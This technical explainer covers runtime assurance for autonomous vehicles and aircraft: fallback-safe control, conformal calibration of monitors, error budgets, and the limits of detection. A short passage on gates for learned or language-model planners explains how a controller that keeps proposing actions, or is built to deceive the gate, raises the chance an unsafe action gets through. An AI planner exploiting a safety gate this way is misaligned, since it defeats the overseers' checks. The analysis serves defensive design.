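Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from the new state. The fallback-safe version relies on four things:

- a model of the machine's motion, with known limits on disturbances such as wind;
- a set E of tolerable perception errors (any error outside E is a perception fault, and can be arbitrarily large);
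- a fallback measurement that always stays accurate, such as speed from wheel sensors, though it needn't reveal the full state;
- a recovery region, which is a set of safe states where a simple policy can keep the machine using only the fallback measurement.

For a delivery drone, the recovery region could be every state in which it has landed in a field. The drone doesn't need to detect obstacles once it is on the ground.

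At each step, the controller computes a nominal plan for the task and a fallback plan that uses only the fallback measurement. The fallback plan must keep the system safe and bring it to the recovery region within a fixed number of steps, for every disturbance the model allows and every true state consistent with the camera's estimate. Both plans must begin with the same action.

The controller carries out this shared action and checks the monitor again. If the monitor raises an alarm, the controller ignores the new camera estimate and continues with the old fallback plan. The machine has already completed that plan's first step, so the remaining steps still lead to the recovery region. If there is no alarm, the controller makes new plans. A valid fallback plan always exists while perception is reliable, because the controller can add a step of the recovery policy to the rest of the old plan.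 Black-Box Simplex uses a similar induction but assumes the starting state is known.

A larger E makes the machine more cautious in normal operation, but a smaller E triggers the fallback more often.

Sinha and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone that had to cross a road where it couldn't safely land. They gave the drone a perfect monitor, so the test covered only the planning. The drone slowed near the road and crossed once it had a plan for landing on the far side. With a controller that looked for a landing place only after the drone lost its vision, the drone came down on the road.

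### Calibrating the alarm

With a sound model and fallback plan, the remaining danger is a perception fault that the monitor misses. The monitor checks a score at every step, but the scores within a run aren't exchangeable, so the calibration uses at most one score per run:

1. Record independent runs in which the true state is known.
2. In each run, find the first perception fault and record its anomaly score. Skip runs without a fault. Call the number of recorded scores m.
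3. In deployment, count how many recorded scores are higher than the current one. If that number is r, raise the alarm when (r + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ 1 − δ, breaking ties at random.

The alarm therefore sounds unless the current score is lower than nearly all the recorded ones. By the usual rank argument of conformal prediction, the monitor misses the first fault of a new run with probability at most δ + 1/(m + 1). Checking the score at earlier steps can cause false alarms but can't raise this probability, because an early alarm also sends the machine to safety.

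The end-to-end theorem assumes that a valid fallback plan exists at the start and that the monitor raises no alarm at the first step. Then

P(the run stays safe up to its time limit) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − d(P, Q).

P is the distribution of states, estimates and scores at the first fault in calibration. Q is the corresponding distribution in deployment, for runs without an earlier alarm. The total variation distance d(P, Q) is generally unknown, and Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions.

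Engineers can remove this term by calibrating in the deployment conditions with the same controller. During calibration, a supervisor that knows the true state triggers the fallback at each fault, which also keeps the calibration runs safe. P and Q can still differ, contrary to the paper's claim, because runs with early alarms drop out of Q, and these may be the runs with higher scores. The bound still holds because, up to a missed fault, the deployed system behaves exactly as it would under the supervisor. A miss therefore requires an unusually low score at the first fault of a supervised run, and the rank argument already limits the probability of such a score.

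The usual conformal minimum applies, so a bound of 0.01% needs 9,999 recorded faults. The theorem's bound is conservative because it treats every run as if it had a fault. If only one run in 1,000 has a fault and d(P, Q) is zero, a monitor that misses at most 10% of faults leaves a risk of at most 0.01% per run. That risk would rise if faults became more frequent, as they could in worse weather.

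### The aircraft-taxiing experiment

The main experiment used a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. E allowed errors of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position. The fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. The anomaly score came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training images and usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly.

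Each run began in clear conditions. In a third of the environments, visibility started to worsen after 13 to 19 seconds because of darkness, rain, snow, motion blur or image noise. In an earlier demonstration without the fallback, rain caused all 20 simulated aircraft to run off the runway.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. Only about 33 of the calibration runs would have had bad conditions, so the threshold depended on a small number of faults. The measured miss rate stayed below the bound at every risk level. With the bound set to 10%, no aircraft left the runway, whereas a 10% rate would have meant 90 of the 900 runs. False alarms were close to zero even with the bound set to 5%.

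The paper plots the fallback's stops but doesn't give their number. Since about 300 test runs had bad conditions and false alarms were rare, the fallback probably took over in no more than about a third of runs. More than 80% of the aircraft it stopped would otherwise have left the runway. The others stopped unnecessarily, and the design has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

The calibration data came from the new setting and had the same mix of weather as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can protect a network from weather missing from the network's training data, provided that the monitor's calibration data included it. Sinha and colleagues compare this to making a few trial runs in Europe with an aircraft trained on American runways. The experiment doesn't test weather missing from both the training and calibration data. If fog caused 5% of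 the faults in deployment and none in calibration, d(P, Q) would be at least 0.05, and the 10% bound would rise to at least 15%.

The simulation also violated one condition of the theorem. A small perception error can make a stopped aircraft appear to be outside the recovery region, so the planner might find no valid plan. When that happened, the simulation triggered the fallback too.

### A warning for test pilots

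Trial runs are harder to arrange when the manoeuvre itself is dangerous. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to measure how an aircraft behaves, so its exact parameters are unknown beforehand. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) calibrate a warning on simulated flights with randomly drawn parameters. In their example, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe if lateral acceleration reaches 0.5g, and the warning should come at least 0.25 seconds before that.

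The monitor uses the last three sensor readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. It then computes

score = (distance to nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to nearest safe example)².

A low score means that the predicted state resembles those just before a violation. To set the threshold, the researchers simulated flights until they had 50 unsafe ones, and scored each against the others. To keep the miss rate to at most 10%, the monitor warns the pilot whenever the score is no higher than the 46th smallest of these 50. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%.

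Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration on ten such data sets and tested the monitor on 500 simulated flights. The average miss rate stayed within the limit. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms on safe flights than every alternative except one, which compared the predicted acceleration directly with the 0.5g limit. That alternative can't be used when engineers can judge a flight's safety only afterwards, for example through a slow structural analysis.

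Simulating more flights could lower the guaranteed miss rate with little effort, but it wouldn't make the simulator a more accurate model of the real aircraft. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft's parameters come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If that distribution is wrong, or the simulator's linear equations leave out something important, the miss rate can exceed the guaranteed limit however many flights the engineers simulate.

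The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the warning. A quarter of a second is roughly the time a person needs to react to a simple signal, so the aircraft may pass the limit before the pilot's correction takes effect. The design includes no check that the aircraft can still recover when the warning sounds.

### Routing inputs between two models

A gate can also choose between two prediction models before either one runs. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use a simple, interpretable model where it is accurate enough and send all other inputs to a slower black-box model. They call an input safe if the simple model's error exceeds the black box's by no more than a tolerance τ. The gate scores each input. They set its threshold using a Clopper–Pearson bound on held-out data, aiming to ensure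 with 90% confidence that at most a share α of the inputs sent to the simple model are unsafe.

Whether any threshold can achieve this depends on how many inputs are safe to begin with. Let π be the share of safe inputs, S the share of safe inputs that pass the gate, and F the share of unsafe inputs that pass. The unsafe share among those that pass is (1 − π)F/((1 − π)F + πS). This is at most α exactly when

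S/F ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α)/(πα).

The table shows this requirement for α = 20%, with results averaged over 35 data sets. The models had to predict the accuracy that neural networks would reach with different training settings.

| Extra error allowed (τ) | Safe inputs (π) | Required S/F | Inputs sent to simple model | Unsafe share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 16% | 21 | 0% | – |
| 0 | 43% | 5.3 | 0.3% | 3% |
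| 0.5 | 66% | 2.1 | 24% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 74% | 1.4 | 45% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 0.9 | 66% | 12% |

When 82% of inputs are safe, even a random gate meets the 20% limit. To meet a limit of 0.01%, a gate would have to pass safe inputs about 2,200 times as often as unsafe ones. The gates in the experiment were far less selective. At τ = 2.0, the typical gate ranked a random safe input above a random unsafe one only 59% of the time.

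Uddin and colleagues also tried ordinary conformal prediction, sending an input to the simple model if the upper bound on that model's extra error was below τ. At α = 20%, the unsafe share exceeded the allowed limit in 56% of the cases where this method used the simple model. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all inputs, but the method selects inputs with low predicted errors, including many where the prediction is too low.

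The gate exceeded its limit in 12% of such cases at α = 20% and in 21% at α = 10%. These figures don't directly contradict the 90% confidence level, because a gate that sends nothing to the simple model also counts as a success. They also come from small test sets, where the measured share can exceed the limit by chance. But the proof has a gap. The algorithm starts with the threshold that passes the most inputs and tries stricter ones until one satisfies the bound, so every failed attempt gives it another chance to accept a bad threshold by luck. The testing principle that Uddin and colleagues cite requires the search to stop at the first failure.

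Dividing the 10% failure probability among all 300 or so candidate thresholds would largely fix this. At α = 20%, a sample with no errors would then need at least 36 inputs to justify a threshold, up from 11.

### Comparing the three guarantees

| Design | What the bound limits | Horizon | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback-safe MPC | Probability that a run becomes unsafe | One run, up to a time limit | New kinds of perception fault, stronger disturbances or a faulty fallback sensor |
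| Flight-test monitor | Share of unsafe flights without a timely warning | One manoeuvre | An aircraft or manoeuvre unlike the simulated ones |
| Gated routing | Share of unsafe inputs among those sent to the simple model | Average over single inputs | A change in the inputs or in either model's errors |

Only the fallback-safe bound can go directly into an error budget, because it already covers what happens after the alarm. For gated routing, a 20% limit on 66% of inputs means up to 13% of all inputs may get a worse prediction than the tolerance allows, and engineers still have to estimate how often that causes harm. If one flight in 20 would become unsafe, the flight-test monitor's 10% miss rate leaves 0.5% of flights unsafe without a timely warning. Engineers also have to budget for how often pilots get the warning but can't recover in time, which Feldman and colleagues don't estimate.

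## How are the separate errors added into one budget?

Most designs other than fallback-safe MPC produce several separate figures, such as a world model's error rate, a monitor's miss rate and a fallback's failure rate. Engineers have to combine these across components and over every decision the system makes before they can compare the result with an error budget.

### Adding errors over time

In the simplest case, a world model is wrong with probability ε at each step, and the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, used in the first section, gives the probability that it makes no error in n steps. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 steps, or just under three hours of driving at ten decisions a second, that probability is 0.905.

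Multiplying like this is valid if errors at different steps are independent, or if ε limits the chance of an error at each step whatever happened before. Real errors often meet neither condition. The union bound avoids the problem by adding instead of multiplying:

P(at least one error) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, because the sum counts every outcome with an error at least once. It counts outcomes with several errors several times, so it can be too high but never too low. For the 100,000 steps, the union bound is 0.1, compared with 0.095 from the formula that assumes independence, so dropping the assumption raises the result only slightly.

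The union bound is loose when errors cluster. Suppose dirt on a lens makes the model wrong for 1,000 steps at a time. If the model averages 0.1 wrong steps per drive, such an episode occurs about once in 10,000 drives. The union bound puts the chance of an error during a drive at up to 0.1, which is a thousand times too high. Counting errors per drive instead of per step avoids most of this overestimate. It also keeps the sum useful for longer, since the per-step bound reaches 1 after 28 hours at an error rate of 10⁻⁶ per step.

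Engineers can also start from the total and divide it. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk over time, splits a failure probability δ evenly over three components and T steps, so each share is δ/(3T). For δ = 1% over an hour of driving, each share is about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The system's risk estimates must be accurate to within the same amount, which would be very hard to demonstrate. Dividing evenly is simple but can be wasteful, because a component that almost never fails gets as large a share as one that often fails.

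### The risk ledger

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives an error sum for a complete system with a primary controller, a gate and a fallback. The gate acts as a Simplex decision module, and the primary controller could be a learned policy or a language-model planner. An action is viable in a given state if it leaves the system in the recoverable set.

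The gate doesn't know the exact state, so at each step t it computes a set Cₜ of states that it can't rule out. It should admit an action only if the action is viable in every one of them. If a car's sensors place an obstacle between 55 and 65 metres away, for example, the action must be safe at 55 metres. Three things can go wrong:

- The true state lies outside Cₜ at some point in the run. Let Γ be an upper limit on the probability of this.
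- The gate admits an action at step t that isn't viable everywhere in Cₜ. Let εₜ be an upper limit on that probability.
- The certificate that engineers established at design time fails, for example because the brakes are weaker than the model assumed. Let η be an upper limit on that probability.

If none of these happens, every action the gate admits is viable in the true state, and the fallback always takes over from a state it can handle. The run is therefore safe. An unsafe run needs at least one of the three, so by the union bound

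P(the run becomes unsafe) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Suppose that for an hour's drive Γ and η are both 10⁻⁵ and each εₜ is 10⁻⁹. The 36,000 admission decisions add 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the total is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. Although εₜ is the smallest individual error, it contributes the most because it recurs at every step.

Like the Simplex proof, this bound holds for any primary controller, even one that engineers replace during a run, provided that every action passes through the gate. Wan and colleagues describe a gate that breaks this condition because it skips its check when the primary controller reports high confidence. Such a gate would never check a controller that always reports high confidence.

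This work is a draft (version 0.5, September 2026) with no experiments. The proof is short and easy to check, so the main difficulty is finding values for the three terms. Wan and colleagues leave open how engineers should compute the viable actions or establish η, which includes the possibility that the world model is wrong. They also prove a limit, covered in the next section, on what any gate can achieve when its observations can't distinguish two states.

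### One bound on the estimates, and a fixed check

Engineers could replace Γ with a separate bound on the estimation error at each step and add up the bounds. To keep an hour's total below 0.001, each step's bound would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate's margin would have to be 5.6 standard deviations on either side, compared with 3.3 for a single estimate at 0.001.

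A bound on the whole run can allow a narrower margin than a sum of step-by-step bounds, because errors at neighbouring steps overlap. A sensor that misplaces an obstacle will probably still misplace it a tenth of a second later. The sum counts this mistake at every step, while the run-wide bound counts it once. The run-wide bound also avoids the need for each step's bound to hold given any earlier history, which ordinary conformal coverage doesn't provide.

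Engineers can bound the estimation error over a whole run by scoring each recorded run by its largest error, as the method for controller updates does with model error. Wan and colleagues warn that a set calibrated on one controller's runs may fail for another. Engineers would therefore have to recalibrate after replacing the primary controller, unless their bound depends only on sensor noise, whatever the controller does.

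The set must also cover all parts of the state at once. If a state has 13 coordinates and each has its own independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. Widening each interval from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations restores 95% joint coverage by the union bound, again assuming normal errors.

If the gate checks actions with a fixed calculation that covers every state in Cₜ, each εₜ is zero, so the middle term of the ledger disappears and the bound is Γ + η. For the car, this calculation could be a braking-distance formula evaluated at the shortest possible distance. The total in the example would fall from 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. A gate that tests actions with a limited number of random simulations can't remove the term, because the simulations may miss the dangerous case.

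Removing randomness isn't enough, because a trained network that rates actions may give the same wrong answer every time. The engineers have to prove that the calculation covers the whole set, and include in η any doubt about the proof or the code.

### Repeated proposals

A gate's false-admission rate may also apply per candidate action. Suppose the gate admits 5% of unsafe actions, and the primary controller keeps proposing actions until one passes. If every candidate is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it admits one within k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is about 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50.

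A planner that generates many options and retries after each rejection has the same effect as a primary controller designed to deceive the gate. The risk depends on how the gate's errors are related. If they always occur together, the risk stays at 5% however many candidates there are, but if they never occur together, it rises to 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. Without evidence about the dependence, engineers have to assume this worst case, in which the risk for k candidates is k times the rate for one.

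It is better to certify a whole set of actions at once. If Cₜ contains the true state and the gate admits only actions viable throughout Cₜ, then additional proposals do not increase the risk. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible primary controller, the probability of executing a nonviable action equals the probability that the certified set contains one. Any guarantee that holds for every primary controller must therefore limit this probability. The same reasoning explains why the check in Black-Box Simplex must never approve an unsafe plan.

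### A budget for one year

Budgets often cover longer periods than one run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car leaves its operating envelope 0.1 times a year on average. The monitor misses 2% of these shifts, counting late reports as misses, and raises 10 false alarms a year. The fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. If every missed shift and every fallback failure causes harm, the yearly budget is as follows.

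| Source of harm | Calculation | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shift missed or reported too late | 0.1 × 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| Fallback fails after a real shift | 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Fallback fails after a false alarm | 10 × 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | 0.0121 |

Without the monitor and fallback, the shifts would cause 0.1 harmful events a year, so the safeguards prevent almost nine in ten of them. More than 80% of the remaining harm comes from false alarms, because false alarms trigger the fallback about a hundred times as often as real ones do.

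With these numbers, one extra false alarm a year does as much harm as one extra percentage point of missed shifts. A less sensitive monitor could therefore be safer. If raising its threshold reduced false alarms from 10 to 1 and increased the miss rate from 2% to 5%, the total would fall to 0.0061. The calculation assumes that the fallback is as likely to fail in ordinary conditions as after a shift. Engineers should measure the two failure rates separately, because an unnecessary stop on a familiar road may be less dangerous.

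Ten false alarms a year is already a demanding target. A car that drives 300 hours a year and checks ten readings a second makes 10.8 million checks, so the target allows about one false alarm per million checks. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires at least 1.1 million exchangeable calibration readings.

Harm during the detection delay needs its own calculation. Suppose a monitor of stopping distances takes 10 stops to detect a shift, and two of those stops exceed their predicted interval. If there are 0.1 shifts a year and one in 1,000 of these errors ends in a collision, the delay adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.001, or 0.0002 collisions a year. Errors inside the operating envelope also need their own row in the budget.

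The miss rate may be uncertain. If the 2% is a PAC bound with δ = 5%, there is up to a 5% chance that the real rate is higher. If the monitor misses every shift in that case, the budget grows by up to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, more than twice the original entry for missed shifts. With δ = 0.1%, it grows by at most 0.0001 a year.

Fallback failures after real alarms can also account for most of the budget. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 unsuccessful driving episodes with randomised faults. In all 30, the fallback had taken over but couldn't recover, and 24 ended in a safety failure of the vehicle. The study attributes these results to the fallback's limited ability to recover, especially in dense traffic, but also mentions situations that had deteriorated too far by the time the fallback acted. If the car had already left the recoverable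 set, the alarm was too late, and a better fallback might not have helped. If the budget counts late alarms separately from failures caused by a weak fallback, engineers can see which component to improve.

### When one shift weakens both safeguards

The yearly budget uses the same miss rate and fallback failure rate for every shift. Heavy rain could raise both by obscuring the monitor's camera and lengthening the fallback's braking distance. Suppose real shifts raise the miss rate to 20% and the fallback failure rate to 10%. Missed shifts then contribute 0.020 a year, and fallback failures after real alarms contribute 0.008. With the unchanged 0.010 from false alarms, the total is 0.038, about three times the original estimate. If the monitor or the fallback failed in every real shift, the total would be 0.11, slightly higher than with neither in place.

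Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If two redundant components each fail with probability 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n², as Dalrymple and colleagues note. But Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, points out that one component's failure suggests a difficult case, in which the other is also more likely to fail. He considers measuring this dependence infeasible. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, rejected statistical methods for quantifying the reliability of such software, even when it has redundant versions.

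Rushby and Littlewood offer a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the components fail independently. Let P_A be the probability that the first component fails when needed. The second component must be simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in operation. Let P_B be the probability that it isn't perfect. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect second component fails whenever the first one does. Whether the second is perfect tells us nothing about which cases defeat the first, so both fail with probability at most P_A × P_B. A further term C covers causes that the two share, such as a misunderstood requirement:

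P(both fail) ≤ C + P_A × P_B, approximately.

In Rushby's example, P_A and P_B are both 10⁻³ and C is 10⁻⁵, which gives a total risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The shared causes account for about ten-elevenths of that risk, so improving either component would hardly reduce it.

This argument suits a verified fallback better than a statistical monitor, because a monitor with a 2% miss rate isn't perfect. Even a verified fallback must be safe in the real world to count as perfect, so a braking controller proved safe only for good friction doesn't qualify. If the monitor relies on the same friction estimate as the controller, errors in that estimate belong in C. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared sensing, model or timing failures can defeat both the permission check and the fallback, and recommends testing the safeguards together as well as separately.

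Rushby cites a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 as an example of a missed alarm. Two engines stopped because a fault in the fuel-control computers had kept their empty tanks from being refilled from other tanks, which still held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The aircraft's method of checking the health of those computers therefore disabled both the fuel transfer and the warning. As an example of a false alarm, Rushby cites an Airbus A300 whose cockpit displays restarted during a spin recovery in 1997. His formula for monitored systems includes a shared-cause term for each type of error.

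Every entry in these sums needs a rate. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) reports that Kaczmarek bounds the risk over a fixed period using a monitor's measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and delays. Al-Eryani argues that an attacker's interference has no such rate. In a mobile network whose controller relies on measurements from handsets, someone who controls enough handsets can make a dangerous state produce the same readings as a safe one, so a miss rate measured on ordinary faults doesn't apply to such an attack.

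### How many trials a small budget needs

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is at most ε takes about 3/ε independent trials without a failure, by the zero-failure rule from the section on PAC bounds. For 10⁻⁹ per decision, that is about 3 billion trials.

| Target | Confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 4.61 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 95% | 3 billion |

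Assessors used the first target for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the number of tests needed for this target between 10,000 and 100,000, which agrees with the rule. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives the 4.61 million figure and argues that small embedded programs can easily complete millions of tests.

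Aviation sets its failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour rather than per decision. Rushby says testing to this limit would take 114,000 years, which is a billion hours. As with the million-mile drive in the first section, 95% confidence takes about three times as long, or 342,000 years.

The rule also assumes the trials are independent. If a car makes 3 billion decisions on the same few roads, its successes may all have the same explanation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that further failure-free runs may then add no confidence unless assessors have other evidence against a shared explanation. A few isolated failures can sometimes add confidence, because they make strong correlation between the results less likely.

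Audits with large samples can also miss a small group with a high failure rate. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system failed in 2.1% of cases overall but in 15% of cases in a subgroup that made up 1% of the total. An audit of 400 cases certified the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 did so every time. A separate guarantee for the subgroup needs 312 subgroup cases, which would take an audit of about 31,200 cases.

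Engineers can reduce the number of trials by dividing an accident into stages. Suppose harm requires three things to go wrong, each with probability at most 1 in 1,000 given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of harm is then at most 10⁻⁹. About 4,100 failure-free trials of each stage would show this with 95% confidence overall, for a total of 12,300 trials instead of 3 billion. But the trials of the third stage must be run in conditions where the first two safeguards have already failed. If engineers test it in ordinary conditions instead, they are assuming that the failures have no common cause.

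Certification can also proceed in steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, though its fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. Regulators could initially seek confidence in only the first six months of service with a small fleet, then use that record to justify the next six months with a larger one. The first step needs strong evidence from design and verification, because 1,000 flights alone can't show that the failure rate is very low. The approach also assumes that each period resembles the last, so a deployment shift or a major software update would weaken the earlier record as evidence.

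### A certificate for one failure in a billion

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification method that they say gives a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on an AI system's failure rate. A regulator sets the acceptable rate and the conditions it covers. The developer then tests the system without needing access to its internals. Their example is a camera network for emergency braking, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

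The method starts with images that the network classifies correctly. One tool, RoMA, adds random disturbances to each image and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses its tail to estimate the chance of a mistake. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

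That margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for n images and confidence 1 − δ. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence in advance, but they don't give the result, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, testing them would take around 73,000 years. The Clopper–Pearson bound would reduce the sample size to about 4.6 billion independent trials if each gave a pass or fail.

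Fitting a normal distribution lets RoMA estimate very small probabilities from few samples, but the estimate depends on the tail of the curve, beyond the samples. A tail probability of 10⁻⁹ starts about six standard deviations from the mean, while 1,000 samples rarely extend beyond four. If one disturbance in a million causes an unusual failure, 1,000 samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

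Their validation is also far too coarse to support the claim. On small aircraft-collision networks, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact results, a margin ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. It estimated a failure rate of 6.06% in one of two comparisons on text, when the true rate was 6.16%, so the estimate wasn't an upper bound.

The braking example compares a failure rate per image with a limit per hour. At ten images a second, 10⁻⁹ per image could mean up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, 36,000 times the limit. The test also uses only images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians the network misses without any added disturbance. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. They also say full validation would require certifying a real deployed system.

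The proposal more usefully divides the budget by condition, multiplying the failure rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that glare affects 5% of images and causes failures at a rate of 10⁻⁵, scratches affect 1% at 10⁻⁴, and sensor noise affects every image at 10⁻⁷. The total is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per image. If scratches affect 10% of images as the fleet ages, the total rises to 1.06 × 10⁻⁵, although the failure rate in each condition is unchanged. Glare on a scratched lens may need a separate entry, since the combination could be worse than either alone. For conditions outside the certificate, Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that triggers a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but their budget has no entry for missed alarms or failed manoeuvres.

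## Which shifts can no monitor catch?

An error budget can account for missed alarms only if engineers can bound how often the monitor misses. Under some shifts, the monitor receives the same or nearly the same data whether or not the system is in danger, so a better algorithm can't fix the problem. Designers need other sensors, observed outcomes from deployment, or limits on what the system may do.

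### States that look alike

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h with 90 metres of clear road ahead. The road is either wet or covered in ice that looks wet. If the car accelerates to 50 km/h, it will have about 60 metres left. From that speed, it needs 25 metres to stop on the wet road and 98 on the ice. A gate like the one in the previous section must either admit or reject the acceleration.

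Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every such gate. Let r be the highest acceptable probability that the gate admits an unsafe action on the icy road. Let β be the probability that it refuses the acceleration on the wet road, where accelerating is safe. Let δ be the total variation distance between the observations the gate receives on the two roads. Then

r + β + δ ≥ 1.

Accelerating on ice is unsafe, so the gate admits it there with probability at most r. The gate's decision depends only on its observations and any random numbers it generates, so the probability of admission is at most δ higher on the wet road than on ice, by the definition of total variation distance. The probability of admission on the wet road is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ r + δ.

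With δ = 0.1 and r = 0.001, the gate can allow the acceleration at most 10.1% of the time on a wet road. A gate can come close to this limit. Suppose one wet road in ten shows ripples that never appear on ice, and the others look exactly like ice. The gate can allow the acceleration whenever it sees ripples and, at random, 0.1% of the time when it doesn't, so it allows the acceleration on 10.09% of wet roads. To allow it 99% of the time at the same risk, δ would have to be at least 0.989.

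Collecting more readings can increase δ, but only slowly. Wan and colleagues show that if the noise is independent and normally distributed, and the average reading differs by s standard deviations between the two states, δ is at most s√T/2 after T readings. With s = 0.02, 100 readings give a δ of at most 0.1. Reaching 0.989 takes at least 9,800 readings, or about 16 minutes at ten a second. If s is zero, more readings don't help. The car could instead brake lightly to test the surface, which may produce a much larger difference. The theorem therefore rules out a solution only when no available test can tell the states apart.

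Wan and colleagues give designers three ways to deal with ambiguity that remains:

- They can exclude one of the states in advance, for example by keeping the car off the road in freezing weather. Any error in that argument counts towards the design-time term of the risk ledger.
- They can restrict the system to actions that are safe in both states. At a steady 30 km/h, the car can stop within 36 metres even on ice.
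- If no proposed action is safe in both states, the fallback can take over, provided that it is safe in both.

A designer could also accept the risk, though the worst-case framework doesn't allow this. If deceptive ice occurs on one journey in 100,000, a gate that always accelerates causes a collision on at most that fraction of journeys. But the fraction would be higher in a colder region, and if the two roads look identical, the gate couldn't detect the increase from its observations.

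### Identical inputs, different outcomes

Concept shift can reduce δ to zero. For example, two worlds might have the same roads, speeds and weather, but the cars in one have their original tyres and the cars in the other have the harder tyres that lengthen every stop. The sensor readings before braking have the same distribution in both worlds, so a monitor that uses only those readings raises an alarm with the same probability in both. If it gives a false alarm on at most 1% of runs with the original tyres, it detects the harder tyres on at most 1% of runs.

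Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if engineers know the calibration distribution P(x, y) and the deployment inputs Q(x) exactly, they can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if their assumptions leave a single possible relation Q(y | x). If two relations remain possible, a classifier could choose, wherever they differ, a class that is more likely under the first than under the second. It would then be more accurate under the first, although the inputs are the same. Assuming covariate shift leaves one possible relation and assuming label shift leaves a different one, which is why the clinic's data earlier supported two different estimates.

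Methods that estimate accuracy without labels can still work well when their assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of deployment inputs below that threshold then estimates the new error rate. On various image and language data sets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if a shift leaves the inputs unchanged, the estimate stays the same, however many predictions are now wrong.

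*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a test of four monitors on 1.37 million consumer loans from 2008 to 2018. The monitors compared each year's loan applications and model scores with those of 2008. When Solozobov reversed the recorded outcome, default or repayment, for up to 25% of a year's loans, none of the monitors' readings changed. This was inevitable because the monitors didn't use the outcomes, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

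In the unaltered loan records, borrowers and lending standards changed so much that all four monitors signalled a shift in every year from 2012. When every monitor is already in alarm, a lender can't use the alarms to detect a further, harmful change.

Some monitors use disagreement between models in place of labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one with statistical guarantees under certain assumptions. Solozobov considers disagreement the most promising signal of attacks that leave the input distribution apparently unchanged. However, fixed models give the same answers to the same inputs, so their rate of disagreement can't change unless the inputs do. Disagreement therefore can't reveal pure concept shift, though it may reveal changes in the inputs that simpler statistics miss.

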